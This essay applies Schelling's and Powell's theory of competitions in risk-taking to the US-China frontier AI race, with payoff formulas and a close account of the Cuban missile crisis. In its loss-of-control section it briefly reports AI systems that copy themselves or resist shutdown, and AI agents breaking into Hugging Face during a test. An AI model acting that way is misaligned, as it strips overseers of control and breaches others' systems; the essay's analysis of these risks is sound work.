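# The frontier AI race as a competition in risk-taking

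## What is a competition in risk-taking?

A competition in risk-taking is a dispute in which two sides share a growing risk of disaster, and the side willing to accept more risk gets its way. Either side would concede if disaster were otherwise certain, but they differ in how much risk they will accept before conceding. The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out the reasoning for states with nuclear weapons in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and gave such disputes their name in the third chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966).

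The idea may also apply to AI. Companies in the United States and China are building increasingly capable AI systems, and some of the people building them think the result could be a catastrophe for everyone, including the winners. Comparisons with the nuclear age are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear treaties, inspection bodies, deterrence theory and similar sources. Schelling's account is narrower. It is a theory of how one side gets another to concede, and whether it applies to AI depends on details that general comparisons tend to obscure.

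### The threat nobody believes

One nuclear power might tell another to leave a disputed city or face an all-out attack. The second has weapons that would survive the attack and destroy the first in return. If the second power stays, the first must either attack and be destroyed or do nothing, and everyone can foresee the choice. Schelling gives a simpler example of two people in a rowing boat. One threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, but the other does not believe him.

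One remedy is to give up the choice in advance. American troops were stationed in Europe partly as a "trip wire", so that an attack would involve the United States whether or not its leaders wanted to fight. This can deter an opponent from starting something, but it works badly for making him undo what he has already done. The threatener would then have to start the disaster himself, and he gains nothing by starting one that is certain to harm him too. Commitment can also lead to disaster if the opponent doesn't learn of it or has already committed himself.

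A vaguer threat, such as "we might attack", works no better. Whoever makes it admits that the decision is still his, and the opponent can guess what he will decide when the moment comes.

Schelling proposed threatening a chance of disaster. In his example, a man in a boat who wants his passenger to row can start rocking it. This can work even if he doesn't want to drown and his passenger doesn't think he is mad. Each lurch adds to the chance that the boat will capsize, and the passenger can end the danger by picking up the oars.

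He put this into a small game. The threatener gains 1 if the opponent complies and 0 if the opponent defies him unpunished. The opponent gets 0 from complying and 1 from unpunished defiance. Punishment costs the opponent X and the threatener Y. Now let defiance bring the punishment with probability π. Defying is then worth (1 − π) − πX to the opponent, which falls below zero when

π > 1/(1 + X).

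If the disaster is ninety-nine times as bad as the prize is good, a chance of disaster just over 1 per cent is enough to make the threat work. The threatener has no reason to go much higher. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) point out in a paper on the Cuban missile crisis that a threat that always worked would do the threatener no harm, however large it was. But because errors are possible, a sensible strategist leans towards the smallest threat that will work.

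### Leaving something to chance

Schelling required that the final decision to carry out a threat lie partly outside the threatener's control, and he called this kind of threat one that leaves something to chance. The probability cannot come from the threatener's own free choice, because if he rolls a die in private and then decides whether to honour the result, his opponent will expect him to ignore any roll that commits him to carrying out the threat.

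Schelling's purest example is a box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and if it lands on a certain combination, the box sets off a total war. The box's owner shows the other side that it will keep running until they meet his demands and that he cannot switch it off before then. He never has to decide to go to war, so they cannot count on his reluctance to fight. Schelling added that the tactic may be safer the more automatic the box is, because an opponent who knows that nobody can stop it has less reason to hold out and test the owner's nerve.

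Schelling thought a crisis between nuclear powers could escalate by chance. Forces on high alert can react to a false alarm, officers act on delegated authority, and leaders misread each other. A cabinet's decision can depend on who happens to be in the room. A small war between great powers therefore carries some chance of becoming a large one, even if both governments work hard to keep it small. He argued that this chance was much of what made Western forces in Europe frightening. He pictured a series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of detonation rising as an invader moved from one to the next.

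To make a threat of this kind, the threatener must start carrying it out. Schelling imagined a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and demands that the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe him until he speeds up, but once he does, both may die before the hitchhiker understands what is happening. The threat depends on there being speeds at which a crash is possible but not certain. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to leave the road at sixty, the driver could not make this threat.

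Time therefore matters as much as probability. Schelling wrote of subjecting both sides to a 1 per cent risk of enormous disaster for each week that the opponent fails to comply. Statisticians call this quantity a hazard rate: the chance of disaster in the next unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is h per week, the chance that disaster has struck by the end of week n is

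1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

A risk of 1 per cent a week adds up to about 5 per cent after five weeks, 23 per cent after half a year and 41 per cent after a year. Each side is tempted to hold out for one more week because the added risk is small, but the total keeps rising. A month without disaster doesn't show that the estimate was too high. Schelling compared drawing that conclusion to surviving one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette and deciding that the game is safe.

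### What conceding has to achieve

The opponent must also be able to end or reduce the danger by complying, a condition that gets less attention than the element of chance. In one of Schelling's illustrations, a small European nuclear power wants Soviet troops out of Hungary, and each day it sends a missile over the Soviet Union with a warhead that explodes at random. If this pressure works, it is because the sooner the troops leave, the sooner that particular danger ends or shrinks.

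Schelling's algebra makes it possible to see how much depends on this. He allowed for a threat that sometimes goes off although the opponent has complied, like a watchdog that bites passers-by as well as burglars. Let a be the fraction of the threatened risk that remains after compliance. The threatener then gains from making the threat only if π < 1/(a(1 + Y)). Schelling left the opponent's share of this leftover risk out of the lower limit. Put it in, and the opponent complies only if

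π > 1/(1 + (1 − a)X).

Suppose that, for both sides, disaster would be ninety-nine times as bad as the prize is good. If 40 per cent of the risk remains after the opponent yields, a threat is worth making when it carries between about a 1.7 and a 2.5 per cent chance of disaster. If 60 per cent remains, the opponent won't yield to a threat below about 2.5 per cent, but the threatener expects to lose by making one above about 1.7 per cent, so no threat is worth making. The same is true whenever more than roughly half the risk remains. If all of it remains, no threat can succeed, because the opponent faces the same danger whether he yields or not. The game is highly simplified, and it has no danger until somebody makes a threat, which is not true of AI. But it shows that a shared risk of catastrophe, however large, gives nobody leverage unless yielding reduces it.

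### The slope

Schelling defined brinkmanship as the deliberate creation of a recognisable risk of war that one does not completely control. He described the brink as "a curved slope" that gets steeper towards the chasm, where a person may slip despite his best efforts and drag down an adversary roped to him. Neither the people on the slope nor those watching can tell exactly how great the risk is, or how much a few more steps would add. Schelling rejected the common picture of the brink as the sharp edge of a cliff, because someone on firm ground there can look down, decide not to jump and walk away, and the adversary roped to him knows this.

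In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling returned to the example of two climbers tied together by a rope. If the rock is solid, the air is still and both have a good head for heights, neither can frighten the other by approaching the edge. Loose stones, gusts and a tendency to dizziness make it possible for a climber to threaten a fall without intending one.

A chess variant in the same chapter makes the difference exact. Schelling added a fourth outcome, disaster, which leaves both players worse off than losing. Under his first rule, disaster follows at once if one player's knight and the other's queen are both across the centre line. Competent players never reach it, because whoever crosses first keeps the other's piece at home, since the second player would have to cause the disaster knowingly. Under his second rule, the referee rolls a die when both pieces are across, and disaster comes only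 on a one. Otherwise play continues, and he rolls again after each move while both pieces remain across. The second player may now cross on purpose, accepting a one-in-six chance of disaster in the hope that his opponent will retreat before the next roll. Some games between competent players will therefore end in disaster.

### Neighbouring kinds of contest

A competition in risk-taking resembles Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but it unfolds over time. In the standard version of Chicken, each driver chooses once whether to swerve or go straight, and if both go straight they certainly crash. A driver wins by being visibly unable to swerve. In a competition in risk-taking, both sides can hold firm for a while and survive, watch each other, and give up later. They can also perish even though each meant to give in tomorrow, which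 cannot happen in the one-shot game. Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff, quoted in Athenarium's *Brinkmanship and the manipulation of shared risk*, call brinkmanship "chicken in real time".

An arms race is a competition in stocks of weapons. Each side buys weapons because the other does, and each tries to have more or better ones. The build-up may make war more likely, but neither side has to demand anything of the other, and a side that stops buying doesn't settle a dispute by doing so. Hatz found that scholars mostly avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. They do accept the term for military applications, and many prefer "technology race" for the rest.

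A race with a finish line is another kind of contest, and the most serious alternative to Schelling's as a description of AI. The first to finish wins a prize, as in a contest for a patent. A team that skips its safety checks finishes sooner but adds danger, and it might be glad to run the same race without that danger. A team that drops out gives its rival a better chance at the prize but doesn't make it stop. The rival may slow down once nobody is chasing it, or it may carry on as before, in which case the team that withdrew has lost the prize and still faces the risk that the rival causes an accident.

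Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the rivalry between the United States and China largely as a competition in risk-taking. They argue that at most one side could win and that, as in past arms races, each might be overtaken or stumble into war. Unlike in past races, both countries could also lose control of the AI they are racing to build.

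### Frontier AI and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist or are being built at a given time. Today these are general-purpose systems that can write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at most cognitive tasks, followed by superintelligence, which would greatly exceed human ability in almost all of them. Rendall and colleagues explain that superintelligence might follow AGI quickly because AI systems that are good at AI research could help build systems that are even better at it. They also report doubts that change could come so fast, since new ideas must still go through procurement and production.

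Loss of control has several definitions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control and there is no clear way to regain it. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers more broadly to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A system that escaped control for a week before engineers recovered it might count under the European definition but would not under the Singapore one. The stricter sense, in which people can no longer correct or stop systems that act against their interests, is the relevant one for a comparison with nuclear war.

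Nobody has observed a loss of control over AI. Researchers study what might lead up to it, such as systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes regulators as having to act on incomplete information. Governments also differ in their attention to this risk. South Korea's AI safety institute covers it, while the American centre concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

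Concern has nonetheless spread well beyond specialists. In the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running. In September a scientific panel backed by the United Nations warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. The same week the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which proposes mandatory testing before release and an international institution that could convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. In November six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI,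 Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which lists loss of control among the risks they pledged to manage.

Signing requires little, and these companies have continued to build AI. Neither the US nor the Chinese government signed either text, and President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. There is therefore good evidence that leading developers and many governments regard the danger as real, but much less evidence that the United States and China do.

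### Instrument or by-product

Schelling's theory does not require AI companies to be trying to frighten anyone with the prospect of catastrophe. A government that puts its forces on alert in a crisis does so for its own protection, but the alert also raises the chance of accidental war, and an opponent who knows this has a reason to stop provoking the crisis. Schelling noted that a threat can be a "by-product" of steps a state has strong reasons to take anyway. An AI developer that hurries for commercial reasons could, in principle, put pressure on a rival in the same unintended way.

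But the Soviet government in his example could reduce the danger by easing its pressure on other countries. If an American laboratory halted tomorrow because a Chinese competitor's haste alarmed it, the competitor would still be building. How much danger remained would depend on who was ahead, what the competitor did next and where the danger comes from. Those facts determine whether shared AI risk is a bargaining tool that one side can use to make the other yield, or a by-product of competing for a prize.

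## How can a shared risk settle a dispute?

Schelling explained why a chance of disaster can be a believable threat. It takes a formal model to work out which side gives way and how much danger both sides face first. Robert Powell, an American political scientist, published several such models between 1987 and 2015. They support much of Schelling's argument, but in some of them the side willing to accept more risk loses.

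### Tolerable risk

A dispute can end in three ways for each side. The side prevails and gets W, it concedes and gets L, or disaster strikes and it loses C. Suppose it could be sure of prevailing by running a total risk of disaster p. Standing firm would then be worth (1 − p)W − pC, and the side should do so as long as this is at least L. Rearranging gives the highest risk worth running, which is the side's tolerable risk:

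p* = (W − L)/(W + C).

With W = 100, L = 20 and C = 900, the tolerable risk is 80/1,000, or 8 per cent. A rival with the same W and C that would get 50 from conceding has a tolerable risk of 5 per cent. If the danger mounts and both know they are heading for a test of limits, the rival yields first because it gives up less by conceding, even though it wants the prize and fears disaster just as much.

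In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) uses an equivalent formula to define what he calls resolve. He argues that resolve is why two nuclear arsenals don't simply cancel out. Each side can destroy the other, but one may care more about the dispute and so be willing to run more risk. The worse a side thinks losing would be, the more risk it will accept. If L were −400 in the example, the tolerable risk would be 50 per cent. A side that thought losing as bad as the disaster itself would accept any risk. The threat of a shared catastrophe would not deter a government that saw a rival's victory in AI that way.

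The formula assumes that conceding ends the danger and that both sides agree on how large the danger is, but either assumption could be wrong for AI.

In this theory, each side hates raising the risk and does so only when backing down looks worse. Some historians and political scientists have treated leaders' reluctance to run risks as evidence against the theory, but Powell replies that the theory predicts this reluctance.

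### When both sides know who is stronger

Suppose the two sides in the example know each other's numbers. The rival expects its opponent to hold out until the risk reaches 8 per cent. If the rival holds out to its own limit of 5 per cent and then gives up, its position is worth 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 900, or 2.5. Conceding at the start is worth 50. Even holding out briefly, at a 1 per cent risk, would lower that value by 9.5 and gain the rival nothing. The rival therefore concedes at once, and neither side runs any risk.

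Powell finds the same result when neither side knows the exact figures but both know which of them is more resolute. The size of the gap doesn't matter either. A side that will tolerate an 8 per cent risk prevails as completely over one that will tolerate 7.9 per cent as over one that will tolerate only 1 per cent. This makes the theory hard to test, because there may be no visible crisis in the cases where a shared risk gives one side the clearest advantage.

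However, at each moment a side weighs only the danger still to come, not the danger it has already survived. If every further week adds the same 1 per cent risk, the fifth week looks just like the first, and no week is too dangerous to enter. The weaker side can then win if the stronger one expects it never to quit, since the stronger side would gain nothing by running risks against an opponent that will not back down. If the weekly risk climbs instead, there may eventually be a week with a 6 per cent risk, which the stronger side would enter but the weaker side would refuse even if victory were certain afterwards. Both can foresee this, so the stronger side has reason to hold on in each earlier week, and the weaker side has no reason to start.

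### Uncertainty about resolve

On Powell's account, dangerous crises arise when each side thinks it is probably the more resolute. The longer neither backs down, the more each learns that the other is tougher than it had thought. Eventually one side backs down because it decides that the danger is too high and its chance of outlasting the other is too low.

Powell models this in his 2003 article. Each side knows how much risk it can tolerate, but has only a probability estimate of how much the other can, and chooses how far to let the risk rise before quitting. The crisis lasts until the risk reaches the lower of the two chosen limits, unless disaster comes first. Powell compares this to an unusual auction in which the side that bids more risk wins, but both sides bear the risk of the lower bid, because the crisis stops there.

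A side that chooses a slightly higher limit gains some chance that the other will quit first, and adds some chance of disaster. The best limit balances the two. It is usually far below the tolerable risk, which is the most a side would accept if it were sure to win. With the probability estimates Powell uses, side 1's limit comes out as

r₁ = 1 − exp[−(τ₁/3τ₂²) × (p₁*/(1 − p₁*))^1.5],

where p₁* is its tolerable risk, τ₁ measures how tough its opponent believes it to be, and τ₂ measures how tough it believes its opponent to be. A reputation for toughness lets a side hold out longer, and facing an opponent with such a reputation makes it quit sooner.

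In Powell's main illustration, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's tolerable risk is 10 per cent or less. A side whose tolerable risk is 10 per cent quits when the danger reaches about 2.5 per cent. Because its opponent often quits before that, this side runs an average risk of only about 1.5 per cent.

The same formula shows how the less resolute side can win. If the two sides with tolerable risks of 8 and 5 per cent have the same reputation as in Powell's illustration, the first holds out until the risk reaches about 1.8 per cent and the second until about 0.8 per cent, so the more resolute side prevails. But the second side might think there is an even chance that the first's tolerable risk is below 5 per cent, while the first still sees an even chance that the second's exceeds 10 per cent. The first side then quits at about 1.2 per cent, while the second would have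 held on until 1.8. The less resolute side wins, helped by the first side's overestimate of its resolve.

Powell also found that such a contest is most likely to end in disaster when the two sides seem evenly matched. The danger shrinks as everyone comes to agree that one side is clearly tougher, even if they are mistaken.

Powell cites the economist Barry Nalebuff, who showed in 1986 that if a crisis becomes dangerous twice as fast, both sides quit sooner and the total risk they run is unchanged. The result holds only if both sides see the risk rising and have time to react.

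Powell applied the model to missile defence. The United States first decides whether to intervene against a small nuclear state, and that state then decides whether to resist. They bid in risk only if neither backs down. A working defence reduces the American loss from a nuclear attack and so raises the risk the United States will tolerate. In the running example, halving that loss, C, from 900 to 450 raises the tolerable risk from 8 to 14.5 per cent. The United States then gets its way somewhat more often. But it also pushes harder in disputes where the small state used to have a clear advantage, which makes the balance less clear. In Powell's illustrations, the chance that a nuclear weapon hits the United States rises as the defence improves, until the defence is very good. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that thought it could recover from a loss of control would accept a higher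 chance of one.

### How greater resolve can backfire

In the 2003 model, extra resolve always makes a side hold out longer. Powell's earlier models, in which the two sides take turns, gave stranger results. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell 1987) shows that the least resolute state sometimes prevails and that some states are more likely to escalate against a more resolute adversary. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988) models a crisis in which each state is unsure of the other's resolve, and the book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (Powell 1990) develops the approach.

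The crisis in the third chapter of the book begins when a challenger disputes the status quo. The defender can submit or take a step towards the brink, and each step adds to the chance of disaster. If the defender escalates, the challenger must choose whether to take a step too. Powell kept these crises very short so that he could solve the game. In the longest one, each side takes two steps and then the defender submits, as he recalls in the next chapter, *Stability and longer brinkmanship crises*. He later relaxed that limit.

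The 1988 article concludes that describing brinkmanship as a contest of resolve is misleading. The more resolute state may lose. As a state's resolve increases, it may even become less likely to prevail and end up worse off on average.

A single round of Chicken shows how this could happen, though it is not Powell's model. Each driver chooses at random whether to swerve, and will keep doing so only if swerving and going straight are equally attractive. If the opponent goes straight with probability q, going straight is worth (1 − q)W − qC, which is the earlier expression with q in place of p. If the first driver has a tolerable risk of 8 per cent, he is therefore indifferent when the second goes straight 8 per cent of the time. The second driver, with a tolerable risk of 5 per cent, is indifferent when the first goes straight only 5 per cent of the time. As a result, the first driver wins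 less often, even though he is more resolute. If his tolerable risk rises to 12 per cent, the second driver goes straight 12 per cent of the time, and the first driver's chance of winning falls from 4.6 to 4.4 per cent. Governments don't randomise this precisely, but the calculation shows how a rival's response can cancel the benefit of caring more.

Several other findings in the 1988 article contradict common advice. Reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable, perhaps because two sides that had wrongly agreed on who was tougher discover that they are nearly equal. Giving a potential challenger a larger stake in the status quo may not make a challenge less likely, possibly because a challenge from a state with much to lose is stronger evidence of resolve and so makes the defender more willing to submit. Crises over severe conflicts of interest are also less likely than crises over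 milder ones.

Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied a class of crises, which they call contests of nerves, without specifying who moves when. Across the class, the more resolved a side is, the more risk it runs and the better it does on average. They say the same holds in every model in Powell's 1990 book in which war can start by chance.

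The disagreement is probably about what to compare. Kenkel and Schram define resolve as a side's private willingness to go to war, and ask how a more willing side fares when its rival's beliefs stay the same. A rival that expects greater resolve quits sooner in the 2003 auction, which helps the resolute side, but stands firm more often in random Chicken, which hurts that side. A government or company that privately cares more about AI therefore has an advantage in these models, but whether it gains from its rival knowing this depends on how the rival will respond.

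Kenkel and Schram also show that the link between resolve and risk may not hold once sides have other ways to get what they want. In one of their examples, a defender chooses between a mild measure, which carries a 5 per cent risk of war and keeps 40 per cent of the disputed asset if war is avoided, and a strong measure, which carries a 20 per cent risk and keeps 75 per cent. The link holds if the measures themselves cost nothing, because a defender that values war at −2 chooses the mild measure and a more resolved defender that values it at −1 chooses the strong one.

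They then assume that taking either measure lowers the defender's payoff. The more resolved defender is also better equipped, so it loses 0.1 from the mild measure and 0.4 from the strong one. The less resolved defender loses almost the same amount from either, 0.45 from the mild measure and 0.5 from the strong one. War is now worth −0.1 to the more resolved defender and −0.3 to the less resolved one. Under these payoffs their choices swap. The more resolved defender takes the mild measure because it loses little by doing so, and the less resolved defender takes the greater risk.

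Their main real-world example is Western military aid to Ukraine. The aid carries some risk of a wider war, but Western governments send weapons to affect the fighting, not in the hope that Russia will back down for fear of a wider war. Much of the rivalry over AI could work the same way. A government that restricts a rival's access to advanced chips is trying to slow the rival directly, whatever it thinks about the risk of catastrophe.

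### More power brings more risk

In most models of brinkmanship, a state's only move is to let the danger grow. Real states also send troops and ships, which affect who would win the fighting. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) adds this choice. In this model, using more military power improves a challenger's chance of winning if the conflict stays under control, but also makes it more likely that the conflict gets out of control.

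In a made-up example of the trade-off, the challenger has the same values as before (W = 100, L = 20 and C = 900) and chooses between three forces.

| Force | Chance of winning if there is no catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe | Average value to the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 0.5% | 39 |
| Medium | 60% | 2% | 49 |
| Large | 80% | 5% | 35 |

All three forces are better than conceding, which is worth 20, and all three carry less than the challenger's tolerable risk of 8 per cent. The medium force is still the best choice. A large force would raise the chance of winning by another 20 percentage points, but the extra three percentage points of catastrophic risk would outweigh that gain.

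The challenger's next move depends on who is more resolute. Powell distinguished three cases in a lecture at Columbia University summarised in the Saltzman Institute's *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (2012). If the challenger is known to be more resolute, it chooses its force as in the table, stopping where the added risk of using a little more power would offset the added chance of success. The two sides do not compete over who will tolerate more risk. Risk is only a drawback of using power, and the challenger would prefer to have the same force without it.

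If the defender is known to be more resolute, the challenger has to hold back further. Suppose the challenger will tolerate a 5 per cent risk and the defender 8 per cent. In a large conflict, the defender could let the risk rise above 5 per cent, and the challenger would have to withdraw. The challenger can prevent this by sending a force so small that the risk can never exceed 4 per cent, though a smaller force is less likely to win the fighting.

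The third case is uncertainty. The challenger may then use a great deal of power because it believes the defender will give way, and the two can enter a crisis with a high risk of catastrophe.

The main result of the 2015 article follows the same pattern: the more likely it is that the defender is more resolute, the less power the challenger uses. Powell also found that a sharper trade-off, in which each addition of force brings more danger, makes very violent conflict less likely but lower-level conflict more likely, which political scientists call the stability-instability paradox. *Threading the Needle* (2025) uses the trade-off to explain when conventional threats work against nuclear powers. One condition is that the challenger has a limited military option that can succeed without crossing the thresholds at which the challenger expects the war to widen.

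More power doesn't always bring more risk, however. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, argues that it can end a war before anything goes badly wrong. In his model the defender chooses how heavily to arm, which sets its chance q of winning a conventional war. The war ends conventionally at a rate of α/(q(1 − q)) and turns nuclear at a rate of n, so the chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange is

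n/(n + α/(q(1 − q))).

The nuclear risk is highest when the two armies are evenly matched, because such wars last longest. With n = 0.01 and α = 0.05, a defender with a 10 per cent chance of winning faces a nuclear risk of about 1.8 per cent. Arming to parity raises the risk to 4.8 per cent. Arming further, until the chance of winning is 90 per cent, brings it back to 1.8 per cent. Schram assumes that a stronger opening blow doesn't itself make nuclear war more likely, and says that models without this assumption need study.

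AI development may involve the same trade-off that Powell describes. If so, a developer, like the challenger in Powell's first case, can run a large shared risk without using it to pressure anyone.

### Contests that cost something certain

A competition in risk-taking is closely related to a war of attrition, in which each side keeps losing at a steady rate until it leaves, and the last one left takes the prize. In a price war, for example, two companies might each lose 10 a month. If winning is worth 80 to the first and 50 to the second, the first can afford to stay for eight months and the second for five. As in a nuclear crisis, the second company should leave at once if it knows this, so a long fight can occur only if the companies are unsure which of them can last longer.

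Schram describes Nalebuff's brinkmanship model as a kind of war of attrition because the mathematics is similar. In brinkmanship, a small chance of a huge loss replaces the monthly bill. If a side has L = 20 and C = 900, disaster would leave it 920 worse off than conceding, so each week at a 1 per cent risk carries an expected loss of 9.2.

After six months of a price war, both companies are poorer, and one may run out of money even if it wants to continue. If they had shared a risk instead and nothing had happened, both would be as strong as when they began. But a contest in risk can destroy the winner along with the loser, while the worst outcome of a price war is usually a large financial loss.

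Nuclear rivals can also harm each other deliberately, instead of leaving to chance whether an all-out war starts. In *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, Powell (1989) modelled states that inflict limited damage to make the threat of further punishment believable. These states prefer smaller, less destructive strikes, but having such options may make a nuclear exchange more likely.

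Frontier AI companies may be competing over both how long they can keep spending and how much risk they will bear. They pay for chips, power and staff every month, and they may also be adding to a shared risk of catastrophe. If one company drops out because it has run out of money, other companies can't infer from its exit how much risk it was willing to bear.

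## Has deliberate risk-taking worked between nuclear powers?

Schelling called the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 a contest in risk-taking, and it remains the case that best fits his theory. American leaders deliberately raised the danger of war, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. Showing that the danger caused the withdrawal is harder, and researchers who have compared many crises disagree about what usually decides them.

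### Signals over Cuba

In 1962 the Soviet Union began installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his ships to sail through it. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States ended the blockade and promised not to invade. In a second letter the next day, he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer and privately agreed to remove the Jupiters. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles from Cuba.

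American leaders wanted Moscow to notice how dangerous the situation was. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) describes how American nuclear forces went on higher alert and missile submarines left port on the day of Kennedy's announcement. Two days later the alert rose to DEFCON 2, one level short of general war. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that the blockade was meant to send Khrushchev a political message, not to shoot Russians. An Air Force general later recalled that the military moves were signals and that the Americans knew the Soviets could see them.

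Recollections like the general's may make a crisis sound more planned than it was, but Kennedy had put the same idea in writing a year earlier, during a confrontation over Berlin. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) quotes his instructions to NATO's military commander, which listed options including air operations to "show the Soviets visibly higher risks of nuclear war". Kennedy acknowledged that such steps might provoke the Soviet Union into attacking first.

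Kennedy's blockade of Cuba was milder than an invasion, which his officials also discussed. He took a risk that he could have avoided by doing nothing, but a smaller one than his forces would have allowed him to take. The challenger in Powell's 2015 model behaves in roughly this way, where using more power also brings more danger.

### Dangers that nobody chose

Other risks arose without any leader's approval. On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The American fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear-tipped missiles under standard alert procedures, and their pilots had authority to fire them. The same day a Soviet commander in Cuba shot down another U-2 without Moscow's permission.

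In the most famous incident, American ships hunted four Soviet submarines that had left for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. The ships dropped practice depth charges to signal the submarines to surface. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed this procedure, but they did not know about the nuclear torpedoes.

The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on submarine B-59. He said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, mistook the explosions for an attack and ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Orlov recalled that Savitsky controlled his anger after consulting two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, and decided to surface (Mozgovoi, *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, 2002).

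The National Security Archive (2022) has published a different version, which Arkhipov gave at a conference in 1997. He said that after B-59 surfaced at night to recharge its batteries, aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights on and fired their cannons past the boat. The captain, Savitsky, was blinded and shocked, and Arkhipov said he could have assumed that war had begun and dived. According to the commander of another submarine, Savitsky did call for a dive and for the torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the stairway. In that commander's account, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back.

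The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. The men who said Savitsky gave it had not witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov had witnessed it, but he described a dive only as something that might have happened and did not mention his own part. It is therefore uncertain how close B-59 came to firing the torpedo.

If the danger was real, it probably gave neither side any leverage. The Americans did not know that the submarine had a nuclear weapon, and the Soviet commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted for Moscow in December. A hidden danger raises the chance of disaster without giving anyone a reason to concede, and one inside an AI laboratory would do the same.

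The U-2 shot down over Cuba was different, because Khrushchev soon heard about it. He also learned that Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, was urging a nuclear strike on the United States. Bell and Macdonald report that both pieces of news deepened his alarm. Khrushchev was alarmed by his own side's actions, which is consistent with Schelling's theory that the danger need not come from the opponent's choices.

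Khrushchev could reduce the danger by conceding, but he could not end it at once. American ships kept pursuing the other submarines after the agreement of 28 October. Ships and aircraft restricted the movements of one of them, B-36, from the evening of the 29th until it surfaced. The blockade lasted until 20 November.

### Why Khrushchev gave way

Pauly and McDermott repeat the common explanation that Khrushchev would tolerate less risk than Kennedy. The timing partly supports it. Khrushchev wrote of a tightening "knot of war" on 26 October, after four days of blockade and alerts, and made his first offer the same day. The accidents of 27 October came too late to explain that offer, though they may have hurried the final agreement. But he demanded more in his second letter, so he can't have wanted only to escape as fast as possible.

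American nuclear superiority might explain the outcome instead. The United States could have launched between 1,000 and 2,000 nuclear warheads at the Soviet Union. The Soviet long-range force consisted of 38 intercontinental missiles, 48 submarines with nuclear missiles, and bombers carrying about 260 warheads. Kennedy doubted that this advantage mattered, saying "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway." *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (Ruiz and Preble, 2026) begins its case against seeking nuclear superiority with his judgement.

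Some of Kennedy's advisers disagreed with him at the time, although McNamara and five other former officials later wrote that nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor. This evidence all concerns how Americans saw the balance. But Khrushchev had to decide whether to withdraw the missiles, and the larger American arsenal may have worried him more than it reassured Kennedy. The United States also had stronger conventional forces near Cuba, so he may have withdrawn simply because he expected to lose the island.

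Bell and Macdonald argue that the private trade left the Soviet Union better off than before the crisis. That would be a strange result if either American arms or American resolve alone had decided the outcome.

The trade and the danger could also have worked together. A side that is offered a better deal will accept less risk to avoid conceding, so by giving up the Jupiter missiles, Kennedy may have made the existing danger enough to persuade Khrushchev to concede.

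The concession also shows that Kennedy, who had raised the risk in the first days of the crisis, preferred a trade to holding out longer in the last days. His reluctance is consistent with Powell's theory, while the deliberate alerts count against the view that leaders only try to avoid risk. Because Kennedy kept the trade secret, people who knew only the public terms would have overestimated how much the alerts had achieved.

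### Accidents still leave a choice

Schelling relied on chance to make threats believable, but Pauly and McDermott object that an accident rarely starts a nuclear war by itself. If a plane is lost, or even if a nuclear weapon goes off by mistake, a leader still has to decide whether to retaliate. If both leaders are certain to decide sensibly, it is unclear why the accident should frighten either of them. Powell made a similar point in 1985, arguing that the threat depends on somebody acting irrationally and that no element of chance remains if that is implausible.

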